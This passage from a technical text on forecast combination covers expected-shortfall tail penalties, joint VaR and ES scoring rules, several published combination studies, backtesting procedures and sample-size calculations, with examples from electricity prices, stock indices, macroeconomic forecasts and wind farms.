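In the earlier example of two crises in 100 periods, forecast A missed by 8 and 4, B by 4 and 8, and C by 5 both times. Minimising ES over the worst 2% of periods with non-negative weights put all the weight on C. With $r = 0.2$, a fifth of the standard deviation of an ordinary error, C gets two thirds of the weight and A and B get a sixth each. This seems more sensible, because C's advantage is small and comes from only two periods.

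Al Taha and Bitar tested their method by predicting hourly electricity prices from demand forecasts, without combining any price forecasts. They fitted it to data from May and June 2013 and tested it on July, which had higher price spikes. At every radius they tried, minimising the worst-case ES gave a lower ES in July than minimising the worst-case mean squared error, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary days. However, they defined the tail as the worst 1% of days, which left only a single day in the tail of the one-month test.

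This protection adds another setting, the radius $r$, which is as hard to tune as $\lambda$. If $r$ is too large, the method returns equal weights. For most forecasters, a ridge term or direct shrinkage will give much the same protection and is easier to explain.

### A default procedure

The thresholds below are rules of thumb for records of up to a few hundred periods.

1. Correct known biases, choose the loss, and compute the mean loss and ES of equal weights as a benchmark.
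2. Start from the tail level that matters to the user and lower it until the tail has at least ten observations and three per forecast. Stop at $\beta = 0.80$.
3. Set $\lambda$ between $1-\beta$ and $2(1-\beta)$, so that tail periods count two or three times as much as others. Use a smaller value if the frontier shows the mean loss rising by more than about 5%.
4. Solve the problem with non-negative weights that sum to one, using squared error in the average term.
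5. Shrink the result towards equal weights by the bootstrap share $V/D$, or by a half if that is impractical.
6. Leave out each bad spell in turn and solve again. If the combined forecasts change little, compare them with equal weights on new data before using them.

Equal weights should stay if the record is too short for the second step. Fifty periods are the minimum for up to three forecasts, and ten forecasts need 150 periods even at $\beta = 0.80$. Equal weights should also stay if removing one crisis reverses the direction in which the weights move, or if $V/D$ is close to 1, because noise alone could then explain why the estimated weights differ from equal ones.

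A changing panel is another reason to keep the limits on the weights, because past errors are a poor guide to the future errors of a survey whose members have mostly been replaced or a model that has just been rebuilt. If all the sources missed alike in every past crisis, reweighting them won't help, and the forecaster needs a new source that fails at different times.

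## Weighting forecasts of tail risk itself

The sections above use ES to measure forecast errors. ES can also be forecast itself, together with VaR, usually for a portfolio's return the next day. Banks make such forecasts daily because the Basel III rules tie their capital for market risk to the ES of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Many models can produce these forecasts, and the results often differ. Combining them does not require a separate tail penalty, because the score that sets the weights already depends heavily on days with large losses.

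Losses still count as positive here, although most of this literature works with returns, for which VaR and ES are negative.

### Why ES cannot be scored alone

A quantity is elicitable if some score is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true value. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and the asymmetric linear loss is one for VaR. ES has no such score, as Gneiting showed in the work on point forecasts cited earlier. In *Estimating Portfolio Risk for Tail Risk Protection Strategies*, Happersberger, Lohre and Nolte (2019) attribute the shortage of methods for combining ES forecasts to the lack of such a score.

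An example shows why ES cannot be scored on its own. One portfolio always loses 5. Another loses 10 with probability 2.5% and otherwise nothing. At $\beta = 0.95$ both have an ES of 5. If a score for ES alone existed, a forecast of 5 would have the lowest average score for each portfolio, and therefore also for a coin toss between them. But the coin toss loses 10 with probability 1.25% and 5 with probability 50%, so its ES is (1.25 × 10 + 3.75 × 5)/5 = 6.25.

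Fissler and Ziegel (2016) found a family of scores that work for VaR and ES together. The counterexample does not apply to the pair, because the two portfolios have different VaRs, 5 and 0. Amendola, Candila and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set*, use a member of this family that, for a VaR forecast $v$, an ES forecast $e$ and a loss $L$, is

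$$S = \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{[L-v]_+}{1-\beta}\right) + \log e - 1.$$

The average of the expression in brackets is the function $F$ from the weighting problem, so its minimum is the true ES, reached at the true VaR. With the true VaR, the average score is $\text{ES}/e + \log e - 1$, which is smallest at $e = \text{ES}$. The score requires a positive ES, which is rarely a problem for daily returns. Changing the units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so comparisons do not depend on the units.

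Suppose model A forecasts a VaR of 2% and an ES of 2.5% at $\beta = 0.975$, while model B forecasts 3% and 4%. If the portfolio then loses 3.5%, A's score is

$$\frac{1}{2.5}\left(2 + \frac{1.5}{0.025}\right) + \log 2.5 - 1 = 24.7.$$

| Model | Score after a loss of 1% | Score after a loss of 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A (VaR 2%, ES 2.5%) | 0.72 | 24.72 |
| B (VaR 3%, ES 4%) | 1.14 | 6.14 |

All losses below VaR give the same score. A is better by 0.42 on the ordinary day and worse by 18.6 on the bad one. If every day were like one of these two, A would have the better average score only when fewer than about 1 in 45 days were bad.

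### Relative-score and minimum-score weights

Taylor (2020), in *Forecast combinations for value at risk and expected shortfall*, proposed two ways of turning such scores into weights. Relative-score weighting looks at each method's own record:

1. Add up each method's daily scores over the estimation window.
2. Give method $m$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\psi \times \text{total score}_m)$, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
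3. Try different values of $\psi$ and keep the one for which the combined forecasts would have had the lowest score in the window.
4. Apply the same weights to tomorrow's VaR and ES forecasts.

At $\psi = 0$ the weights are equal, and a very large $\psi$ puts nearly all the weight on the method with the best record. Small differences add up over a long window. If one method scores 0.01 better per day than another, its total after 1,800 days is 18 points better, and with $\psi = 0.1$ it gets six times the other method's weight.

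Minimum-score weighting looks at the combination instead. It uses one set of weights for VaR and another for the spacing between ES and VaR:

$$v_c = \sum_m w_m v_m, \qquad e_c = v_c + \sum_m u_m (e_m - v_m).$$

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one, which keeps the combined ES at or above the combined VaR. A solver then looks for the weights that minimise the average score of $v_c$ and $e_c$ over the window. With equal VaR weights for A and B, and spacing weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined VaR is 2.5% and the combined ES is 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.4%.

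Relative-score weighting has only one number to estimate but, like weights proportional to 1/ES, it ignores whether methods fail together. Minimum-score weighting can account for this, but it has $2(N-1)$ free weights for $N$ methods. Its criterion also may not be convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum. Amendola and colleagues therefore start the search from several points.

### Ninety methods on six stock indices

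Taylor and Wang (2025) ran the largest test of these schemes in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*. They used 5,400 daily returns, ending in May 2022, for each of six stock indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei. They forecast VaR and ES at $\beta = 0.975$ with ninety methods. Some averaged the worst recent returns, while others modelled volatility or used intraday prices. They fitted the methods on rolling windows of 1,800 days and then the weights on windows of the same length, which left 1,800 days for testing.

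The table shows the percentage improvement over a simple benchmark (the VaR and ES of the last 250 days), averaged over the six indices and five scores. It also includes results for a small pool of six methods and for a repeat of the experiment with 900-day windows.

| Combination | 90 methods, 1,800 days | 6 methods, 1,800 days | 90 methods, 900 days | 6 methods, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
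| Best recent single method | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Simple average | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Average without the mildest forecasts | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Probability averaging | 14.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Relative score | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Minimum score with a ridge term | 14.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 17.1 |

With 90 methods and the longer window, two schemes that do not use past scores to weight individual methods nearly matched the score-based ones. One was a trimmed mean that drops the forecasts with the lowest risk. The other, probability averaging, fits a distribution to each method's VaR and ES, averages the probabilities, and takes VaR and ES from the result. This gives a more cautious forecast than averaging the VaRs. If two methods imply normal returns with standard deviations of 1 and 3, their VaRs are 1.96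 and 5.88, which average 3.92, but the averaged distribution has a VaR of 4.93. Both schemes did well because the pool tended to understate risk. Other kinds of trimming did not help in the same way, and dropping the most cautious forecasts did slightly worse than the simple average.

The score-based schemes gained most from a smaller pool. With six methods and 900-day windows, relative-score weights beat the simple average by 2.2 points but the best recent single method by only 0.3. Taylor and Wang conclude that the two older schemes are hard to beat. They chose the small pools by judgement, for diversity and expected accuracy, so part of the gain may come from better methods. The shorter windows also applied to the individual methods, which may have adapted faster to changing markets, so the gain from 900-day windows does not show that weights need less data.

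Ridge terms that pulled both sets of minimum-score weights towards equality had mixed results. Taylor and Wang ranked 20 methods, including the single method with the best recent performance. With 1,800-day windows and a pool of 90 methods, the ridge terms improved the minimum-score method's average rank from 8.9 to 7.5, though its average improvement over the benchmark fell slightly. In the three smaller pools, its rank got worse. With 900-day windows, its rank improved in every pool except the smallest. The ridge terms therefore tended to help when there were many weights to estimate relative to the amount of data. Their strength was also hard to choose, because Taylor and Wang validated it on the last quarter of each window, and a quarter of 1,800 days contains only about eleven tail observations.

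Happersberger and colleagues also found that weights fitted with a joint score beat the simple average, for a portfolio of stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. Their approach extends Bayer's, which was for VaR alone. The more accurate forecasts clearly helped an investment strategy that scales its holdings to the forecast risk. They helped less in a strategy that cuts its holdings as the portfolio approaches a floor, because this rule made up for some of the bad forecasts.

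### Dropping weak models first

A statistical test can also reduce a large pool. The model confidence set starts with every model and tests whether they all have the same expected score. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst model and tests again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. Amendola and colleagues repeated this every day for 32 models, using the last 1,000 days, and then combined the remaining models with equal, relative-score or minimum-score weights. In a second version, they smoothed the scores so that each value depended almost entirely on the preceding hundred days.

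They tested the combinations on nine stock indices. The table shows the number of indices on which each combination both passed six calibration tests and was in the model confidence set for the test period.

| Combination | Worst 2.5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all models | 3 | 3 |
| Relative score, all models | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum score, all models | 3 | 4 |
| Equal weights, survivors | 5 | 3 |
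| Relative score, survivors | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum score, survivors | 4 | 3 |
| Equal weights, survivors on recent scores | 4 | 3 |
| Relative score, survivors on recent scores | 7 | 6 |
| Minimum score, survivors on recent scores | 6 | 5 |

Selecting models on the full window did not improve relative-score weights, which already give poor models little weight. The improvement came from favouring recent performance. This improvement is only suggestive evidence, because the best of six new combinations will look good partly by luck, and stock indices tend to crash together, so their results are not independent. For the S&P 500, about 22 of the 876 test days were expected to fall in the 2.5% tail and nine in the 1% tail. A single model that used intraday volatility had a better average score for that index than any of the combinations.

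The same kind of test shows that some of the differences in the 90-method study were small. On the score that Taylor and Wang used to fit the weights, the test excluded the simple average and minimum-score weights on only one index each, out of six.

Each model is either kept or dropped, so a few new observations can change the combination abruptly. In *Bagged Pretested Forecast Combination for Tail Risk Measures*, Pohlmeier addresses this by basing the weights on repeated tests with resampled data, and reports more stable forecasts.

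### Estimating VaR and ES in two stages

Minimum-score weighting estimates all its parameters at once, which is hard with many models. Storti and Wang (2021), in *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk*, split the task using the definition of ES as an average of the VaRs beyond a given level. They first combine the models' VaR forecasts separately at several levels, such as the worst 0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5% of outcomes. Their ES forecast is then a constant plus a weighted average of the combined VaRs, with weights that minimise a joint score.

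Wu, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging*, turn the second stage into an ordinary forecasting problem. They first combine quantile regressions to get a VaR forecast $v_t$ for each period. They then compute

$$Z_t = v_t + \frac{[L_t - v_t]_+}{1-\beta},$$

which is again the expression in brackets in the joint score. If $v_t$ is the true VaR, the expected value of $Z_t$ is the true ES. One can therefore forecast $Z_t$ with ordinary regressions and choose their weights by cross-validated squared error, which is a convex problem. As in estimating ES from a sample, a small error in VaR hardly matters.

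In simulations with 400 observations, the method took less than a second, while a method that fitted VaR and ES jointly took about nine minutes. The first method was also usually more accurate than the alternatives, but a robust regression using all the predictors did better when they explained 90% of the variance.

Wu and colleagues also forecast the ES of monthly US stock returns and of quarterly GDP growth. When the estimation window grew over time, their method had the lowest errors throughout. For the worst 5% of GDP outcomes, with rolling windows of 48 or 72 quarters, a method that selects predictors did better. Such windows contain only two to four tail observations. (Anyone who programs their evaluation score should put a minus sign inside the logarithm, because ES is negative in their notation.)

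The weakness of this approach is that $Z_t$ is extremely uneven. For model A in the one-day example, it is 2 on the ordinary day and 62 on the bad one, and squaring the errors makes the bad day count even more. Wu and colleagues suggest a loss that is less sensitive to extremes, but leave choosing its settings to later work.

### Density forecasts weighted by their left tail

Some models forecast the whole distribution of returns, and the usual way to weight them is by the log score, the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual return. In *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules*, Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel use the log score only when the return falls in the left tail. For all other returns, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to returns outside the tail. Without this second term, a forecast could improve its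 score by exaggerating the probability of a crash, like the extremist in the forecaster's dilemma.

In one example, the true distribution is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and the two forecasts are normal distributions with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The log score gives the wider forecast two thirds of the weight and the narrower one a third, while the tail score gives the wider one all the weight. The true probability of the tail is 15%, compared with about 8% under the log score weights and about 11% under the tail score weights. The tail score weights are closer but still too low, because both forecasts understate the tail probability.

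Opschoor and colleagues applied the method to daily returns on four stock indices from 2000 to 2013. Weights that maximised the tail score gave more accurate densities in the left tail and better forecasts of the 1% VaR than equal weights or weights that maximised the log score. But a simpler scheme, which weights each model by its own log score over the whole distribution, was competitive in the left tail.

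### What this means for ordinary forecast errors

None of these studies tests a tail penalty, which would add the ES of the daily scores to their average. They minimise the average alone, in which bad days already count heavily because the score divides the excess over VaR by $1-\beta$. The true VaR and ES always have the lowest expected joint score, a property that is lost with a tail penalty. The joint score therefore does not favour overcautious forecasters, whereas a penalty on Brier scores can.

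The comparison by Opschoor and colleagues is the most relevant here, because it kept the forecasts and the type of weights the same and changed only how much the score concentrated on the tail. The result suggests that bad days can contain information about the weights that ordinary days do not. But financial markets are turbulent in spells, so a model that forecast well last month has a good chance of doing so next month, and there are thousands of days of data to learn this from. A forecaster with a hundred quarterly inflation errors has far fewer bad periods, and their causes may have little in common.

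The effect of pool size is more likely to carry over to ordinary forecasts. A window of 1,800 days has 45 tail observations, which is half an observation per method in the pool of 90 and seven and a half in the pool of six. Score-based weights did better in the small pool, which fits the earlier rule of thumb of at least three tail observations per forecast. Reducing a large pool using criteria other than tail performance is therefore a sensible first step for ordinary forecasts too. Dropping the mildest forecasts is not, because it worked only when the pool understated risk, and neither high nor low forecasts of inflation or demand count as mild.

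Forecasters of ordinary quantities can also use these methods by treating the absolute error of a finished combination as the loss and forecasting its VaR and ES. This doesn't change the combination's weights, but it can show users when a large error is more likely than usual.

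## Testing whether the penalty helps on new data

A tail penalty lowers ES or leaves it unchanged on the data used for fitting, so only new data can show whether it works. Instead of waiting years for new data, a forecaster can run a backtest, which sets the weights at each past date using only what was known then.

### The backtest in order

1. Fix the loss, the tail level, $\lambda$ and the limits on the weights before looking at any test results. If validation sets $\lambda$, repeat the validation inside every estimation window.
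2. Fit the weights at the first test date, using only errors known by then. For forecasts a year ahead, the latest usable error belongs to a forecast made a year earlier. Bias corrections and scaling must also use past data only.
3. Apply the weights to the next forecast, record the loss, move forward one period and repeat.
4. Do this for equal weights, weights that minimise the mean loss, penalised weights, and penalised weights with shrinkage.
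5. Report the mean loss, ES, worst run of losses and weight turnover of each combination.
6. Put a block-bootstrap interval on the differences in ES.

The effect of the penalty is the difference in performance on new data between the penalised weights and the mean-loss weights. Both have to beat equal weights, since a penalty that only offsets some of the error added by estimating weights is not worth using. If shrunk penalised weights beat unshrunk mean-loss weights, the improvement may come entirely from the shrinkage, so it is worth adding shrunk mean-loss weights as a fifth combination.

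ES should be calculated from all the test losses pooled. Averaging a separate ES for each year would treat the worst month of a calm year as a tail event. ES also doesn't depend on the order of the losses, so five bad months in a row count the same as five scattered over a decade. A simple measure of the worst run is the highest average loss over any six consecutive months, or over however many bad months it would take for the user to lose patience or run out of reserves.

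The estimation window takes up much of the data. With 200 months and a window of 120, only 80 months remain for testing, of which four are in the tail at $\beta = 0.95$ and 16 at $\beta = 0.80$. That may be too little data to test the weights, even if there is enough to estimate them.

### An interval for the difference in expected shortfall

To compare two combinations, one can apply the block bootstrap described earlier to their test losses, keeping the two losses from each period together. Both combinations tend to have large losses in the same periods, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between their ES values. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this difference over a few thousand resamples give a 90% interval for it.

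*Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) resamples two forecasts and the outcome together in this way, using blocks of random length. It re-centres the resampled statistics to show how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The weights can stay fixed across resamples because the losses already come from new data. The interval then describes how these particular combined forecasts performed. It doesn't account for the chance that different past data would have led to different weights.

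In *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016) prove that, for independent data, the ES estimate is approximately normal in large samples, even if the loss distribution has a kink at VaR that stops the VaR estimate from being so. In their simulations, the ordinary bootstrap also seems to work for ES. Their theorem requires the losses in the tail to have a finite variance, so if the errors have very fat tails, it is safer to run the test on absolute errors, even if the weights came from squared ones.

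### How many periods a 10% fall requires

For each combination, let

$$g_t = \frac{[L_t - \text{VaR}]_+}{1-\beta},$$

using that combination's own VaR. In large samples, the error in the estimated ES difference behaves like the error in the average of $g_{A,t} - g_{B,t}$. If the true difference is $\Delta$ and periods are independent, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it when

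$$T = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\text{var}(g_A - g_B)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Assume that the loss is the absolute error, that the errors are normal, and that combination B's errors are 10% smaller than A's throughout. At $\beta = 0.95$, the variance of $g_A$ is 0.923 times the square of A's ES. If $r$ is the correlation between $g_A$ and $g_B$, the formula becomes

$$T = \frac{7.85 \times 0.923 \times (1 + 0.9^2 - 2 \times 0.9\,r)}{0.1^2} \approx 725\,(1.81 - 1.8\,r).$$

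The last column of the table repeats the calculation for errors from a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Correlation $r$ | Test periods, normal errors | Test periods, $t$ errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,310 | 14,500 |
| 0.5 | 660 | 7,300 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 4,400 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 1,500 |

A reasonable starting value for the correlation $r$ is about 0.7. If B has the lowest error variance that any weights can achieve, its error is uncorrelated with the difference between the two errors, and so has a correlation of 0.9 with A's error. For normal errors, that makes $r$ about 0.7. The test then needs 400 periods, or 33 years of monthly forecasts, after the first estimation window. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 10% fall in the mean absolute error would take about 180 periods.

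Lowering the tail level to $\beta = 0.80$, with the same $r$, reduces the number of periods required from 400 to about 245. Larger effects also take far fewer periods to detect. A 20% fall at $\beta = 0.95$ takes about 95, but only five of those are in the tail, too few to trust the formula. Overlapping four-quarter forecasts make the periods dependent, which can quadruple the variance and therefore the number of periods required.

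Forecasters with real data can estimate $\text{var}(g_A - g_B)$ directly instead of assuming a distribution. Doing this with the fitting data before the backtest is worthwhile because the test will often be unable to detect any plausible gain. A wide interval around zero is then little evidence for or against the penalty.

### Electricity prices in Britain

Few studies test penalised weights on forecasts of an ordinary quantity. *Risk-Averse Optimal Combining Forecasts for Renewable Energy Trading* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does, and it found smaller extreme errors. The study of ninety methods for forecasting tail risk had no separate penalty, and the study of volatility-index forecasts under stochastic dominance did not report expected shortfall. Other research measures the tail of forecast errors but does not use it to set the weights.

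An early example is *Combining forecasts for electricity prices* by Bordignon, Bunn and colleagues (2011). They forecast British power prices one day ahead for five half-hour periods of the working day, using data from April 2005 to September 2006. They used five models, including regressions with fixed and changing coefficients and others that switch between normal and high-price regimes. The five forecasts can be averaged in 26 combinations of two or more.

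They used 64 days of data to select one model and one combination of models, then tested both on the next 125 days. This is fairer than picking the best model in hindsight, because a user also has to choose without knowing the future. On the usual measures of average error, the selected combination beat the selected model in 79% of comparisons. The combination was statistically significantly better in a third of the tests, and the single model was in about 1%.

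They then compared ES at the 95% and 97.5% levels, counting only differences of at least 5%. The combination had the lower ES in about 35% of cases and the single model in about 7.5%. In the other cases, more than half, the two differed by less than 5%.

Only about six of the 125 test days are in the tail at the 95% level, and about three at 97.5%. Under the assumptions of the sample-size calculation, with $r = 0.7$, the standard error of the difference at the 95% level is nearly 7%. Two equally good forecasts would then differ by 5% or more in the combination's favour about 23% of the time, and just as often in the single model's favour. Any individual case is therefore weak evidence. The imbalance between 35% and 7.5% is stronger evidence, though the cases overlap heavily because they use the same days and often the same models.

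The choice of loss also affected whether a single model or a combination did better. For the half-hour from 1:30 pm, selecting by mean squared error gave a single model with an error of 523 and a combination with an error of 720. Selecting by mean absolute error favoured the combination, which had an error of 10.4, compared with 12.1 for the single model. This was one of the periods with sudden price peaks, which count for far more when errors are squared.

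The test used some hindsight, because Bordignon and colleagues estimated the slow-moving level of prices from the whole dataset, including the days that the models were supposed to forecast. They argue that this affects all the models equally. That argument is reasonable for ranking the models, but the hindsight may have made the largest errors smaller than they would have been in real use.

Their combinations used equal weights, so the study shows that averaging can reduce the tail of the errors, but it doesn't test whether penalising the tail does. They report very similar results with weights that adapt to recent accuracy, as in Bates and Granger, but those weights don't penalise the tail either.

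### Forecast gains treated as investment returns

Goulet Coulombe judges forecasts with other measures of downside risk. As noted earlier, he treats the loss differential $d_t$, which is positive when the forecast beats the benchmark, as an investment return. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by the typical size of the negative ones:

$$\text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min(d_t, 0)^2}}.$$

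Maximum drawdown measures the worst run of underperformance. It is the largest fall in the running total of $d_t$ from an earlier peak, with the total starting at zero.

Suppose the differentials over six quarters are 2, 1, −3, −1, 2 and 5. The Sortino ratio is their average, 1, divided by $\sqrt{10/6} = 1.29$, or 0.77. The running total is 2, 3, 0, −1, 1, 6, so the maximum drawdown is 4, the drop from the peak of 3 to the low of −1.

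If the last differential were 11 instead of 5, the Sortino ratio would double to 1.55 even though the bad quarters stayed the same. Maximum drawdown and an ES computed from the shortfalls against the benchmark would not change. A high Sortino ratio can therefore reflect large gains as well as small failures. The ratio is also misleading for forecasts that do worse than the benchmark on average, because larger failures can bring a negative ratio closer to zero.

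Goulet Coulombe compared US forecasts with a benchmark that predicts each variable from its own last four values. The main test period covered 51 quarters from 2007 to 2019. The table shows how much each forecaster reduced the mean squared error of forecasts one quarter ahead, with the Sortino ratio in brackets.

| Forecaster | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 19% (1.80) | −14% (−0.20) | 25% (1.21) |
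| Kernel ridge regression | 29% (2.85) | −67% (−0.43) | −5% (−0.11) |
| Neural network | 21% (1.09) | 11% (0.33) | 3% (0.05) |
| Random forest | 13% (0.50) | 27% (2.84) | 7% (0.25) |
| Boosted trees with linear terms | 17% (1.11) | 55% (7.73) | 19% (1.61) |
| TabPFN | 20% (1.18) | 29% (1.89) | −5% (−0.10) |

TabPFN is a foundation model, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets that can make predictions from a new dataset without further training. For GDP, it reduced the average error about as much as the professionals did but had a lower Sortino ratio. The professionals did worse than the benchmark on unemployment. For inflation, a neural network with separate parts for different economic influences, such as expectations and commodity prices, had the highest Sortino ratio, 2.00. It reduced the mean squared error by 22%, slightly less than the professionals did.

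Forecasts with similar average gains could have very different Sortino ratios. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the random forest reduced the mean squared error by 20% and the ordinary neural network by 18%, but their ratios were 4.8 and 0.5. TabPFN was best at that horizon, with a reduction of 48% and a ratio of 6.1. For GDP two quarters ahead, the professionals and the random forest both reduced the error by 13%, but the professionals had a ratio of 1.46 and the random forest 0.76.

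The later results are much worse. From 2022 to early 2025 (13 quarters), only ridge regression beat the benchmark for GDP one quarter ahead, and only TabPFN beat it for unemployment. For inflation from 2021 (17 quarters), only kernel ridge regression (12%) and the specialised neural network (7%) had positive gains. The professionals' mean squared error for inflation was about two and a half times the benchmark's. Kernel ridge regression, which had the highest ratio for GDP before the pandemic, had a mean squared error for unemployment nearly ten times the benchmark's. Goulet Coulombe treats the ratios for these short periods only as suggestive.

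Even 51 quarters is a small sample. For GDP one quarter ahead, none of the average gains before the pandemic was statistically significant at the 5% level. A Sortino ratio is even less certain, because a handful of quarters can determine its denominator.

Goulet Coulombe also reports that cumulative underperformance (drawdown) on GDP was small for the professionals and kernel ridge regression, and larger for the neural network and TabPFN. However, some of the published drawdowns do not fit the definition. For the boosted trees on unemployment, the table gives a maximum drawdown of 0.03, but the other ratios imply a shortfall of at least 0.09 in a single quarter. The drawdowns may be on a different scale, and the Sortino ratios are easier to interpret.

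The study's tables do not report ES, and the study uses its measures to judge finished forecasts, not to set weights. It suggests training models directly on such measures as future work. It also provides some indirect evidence for combining forecasts, since the survey forecast is the median of dozens of individual forecasts, and before the pandemic the survey's failures on GDP and inflation were small relative to its gains.

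A tail measure does not always change the ranking of methods. When Goulet Coulombe applied the same ratios to 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, methods with good average accuracy mostly had good risk-adjusted scores too. He measured variation between series instead of over time, so the series a method forecast poorly took the place of bad periods.

### Mixing wind farms instead of forecasts

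A closely related use of ES is choosing where to generate wind power. In the dissertation *On optimal pooling of renewable energy sources through risk-averse portfolio optimization methods*, Han (2022) uses CVaR to choose a mix of US sites whose total output is easier to predict a day ahead. Pooling sites significantly reduced the prediction error, though the amount depended largely on the size of the region. Han also found that pooling reduced the battery capacity required.

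If $w_i$ is the share of capacity at site $i$, the error in total output is the weighted sum of the individual errors, as in forecast combination. But changing the shares changes the amount of electricity produced as well as the forecast, whereas changing combination weights does not change the inflation or demand being forecast.

Diversification therefore reduces errors more for wind farms than for forecasts of a single quantity. Suppose ten forecasts of the same quantity each have an error variance of 2, half from a surprise common to all of them and half from errors unrelated across forecasts. Their simple average has an error variance of 1.1, because averaging doesn't reduce the common part. If ten distant wind farms had unrelated errors of the same size, their average error would have a variance of 0.2. Spreading farms over a larger region helps because weather surprises at distant sites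 have less in common.

Choosing wind farms also involves a trade-off that weighting forecasts does not. A site with hardly any wind is very easy to predict, so minimising the error alone could favour poor sites. The journal version of the first part, Han and Vinel (2022), *Reducing forecasting error by optimally pooling wind energy generation sources*, uses portfolio optimisation to balance the error against average output. The work is good evidence that choosing shares using ES can reduce errors, but it does not show how large a gain to expect from reweighting forecasts of a single quantity.

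### Signs of failure

A lower ES in the backtest can come from a single period. Suppose the five largest errors in 100 test periods are 12, 5, 5, 4 and 4 with mean-loss weights and 7, 5, 5, 4 and 4 with penalised weights, and the next largest is 4 in both cases. ES at $\beta = 0.95$ falls from 6 to 5, an apparent improvement of 17%. Without the period that has the largest error, the two combinations have the same ES. A bootstrap that resamples single periods will omit that period from about 37% of its samples. Those samples will show no difference in ES, so the 90% interval for the difference will start at zero.

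To check whether the gain depends on a single bad spell, the user can leave out each spell in turn and recompute the difference between the results with and without the penalty. A gain that survives this check does not prove much if there were only two crises, but one that disappears is no basis for expecting a gain on new data. If the spell that produced the gain is exactly the kind of event the user fears, it may still be a reason to keep a mild penalty, though this is a judgement about the future that the backtest can't confirm.

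The improvement can also cost too much. The forecaster chose $\lambda$ as the highest acceptable rise in mean loss for each unit by which ES falls, and can hold the penalty to that rate on new data:

$$\frac{\text{rise in mean loss}}{\text{fall in ES}} \le \lambda.$$

If $\lambda = 0.1$ and ES falls by 1, the penalised weights meet the forecaster's own standard if the mean loss rises by 0.05, but not if it rises by 0.15. The same limit applies to the comparison with equal weights. A penalised combination can have a much lower ES than mean-loss weights and still be worse than the simple average on both measures.

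If validation chooses $\lambda$ in each window, the chosen value should normally change slowly, because two successive windows of 120 months share 119 of them. A jump from 0 to the top of the grid and back means that the choice depends on one or two months. The average result over the backtest can still look good, because it mixes periods with a strong penalty and periods with none.

A forecaster should fix one value of $\lambda$ for the whole backtest and also report the results for half and double that value. Trying twenty settings and reporting the best one would tune $\lambda$ to the test data, which the backtest was meant to avoid. If the difference in ES changes sign between neighbouring values, the data are too noisy to support any of them, and equal weights or the shrunk mean-loss weights are safer.
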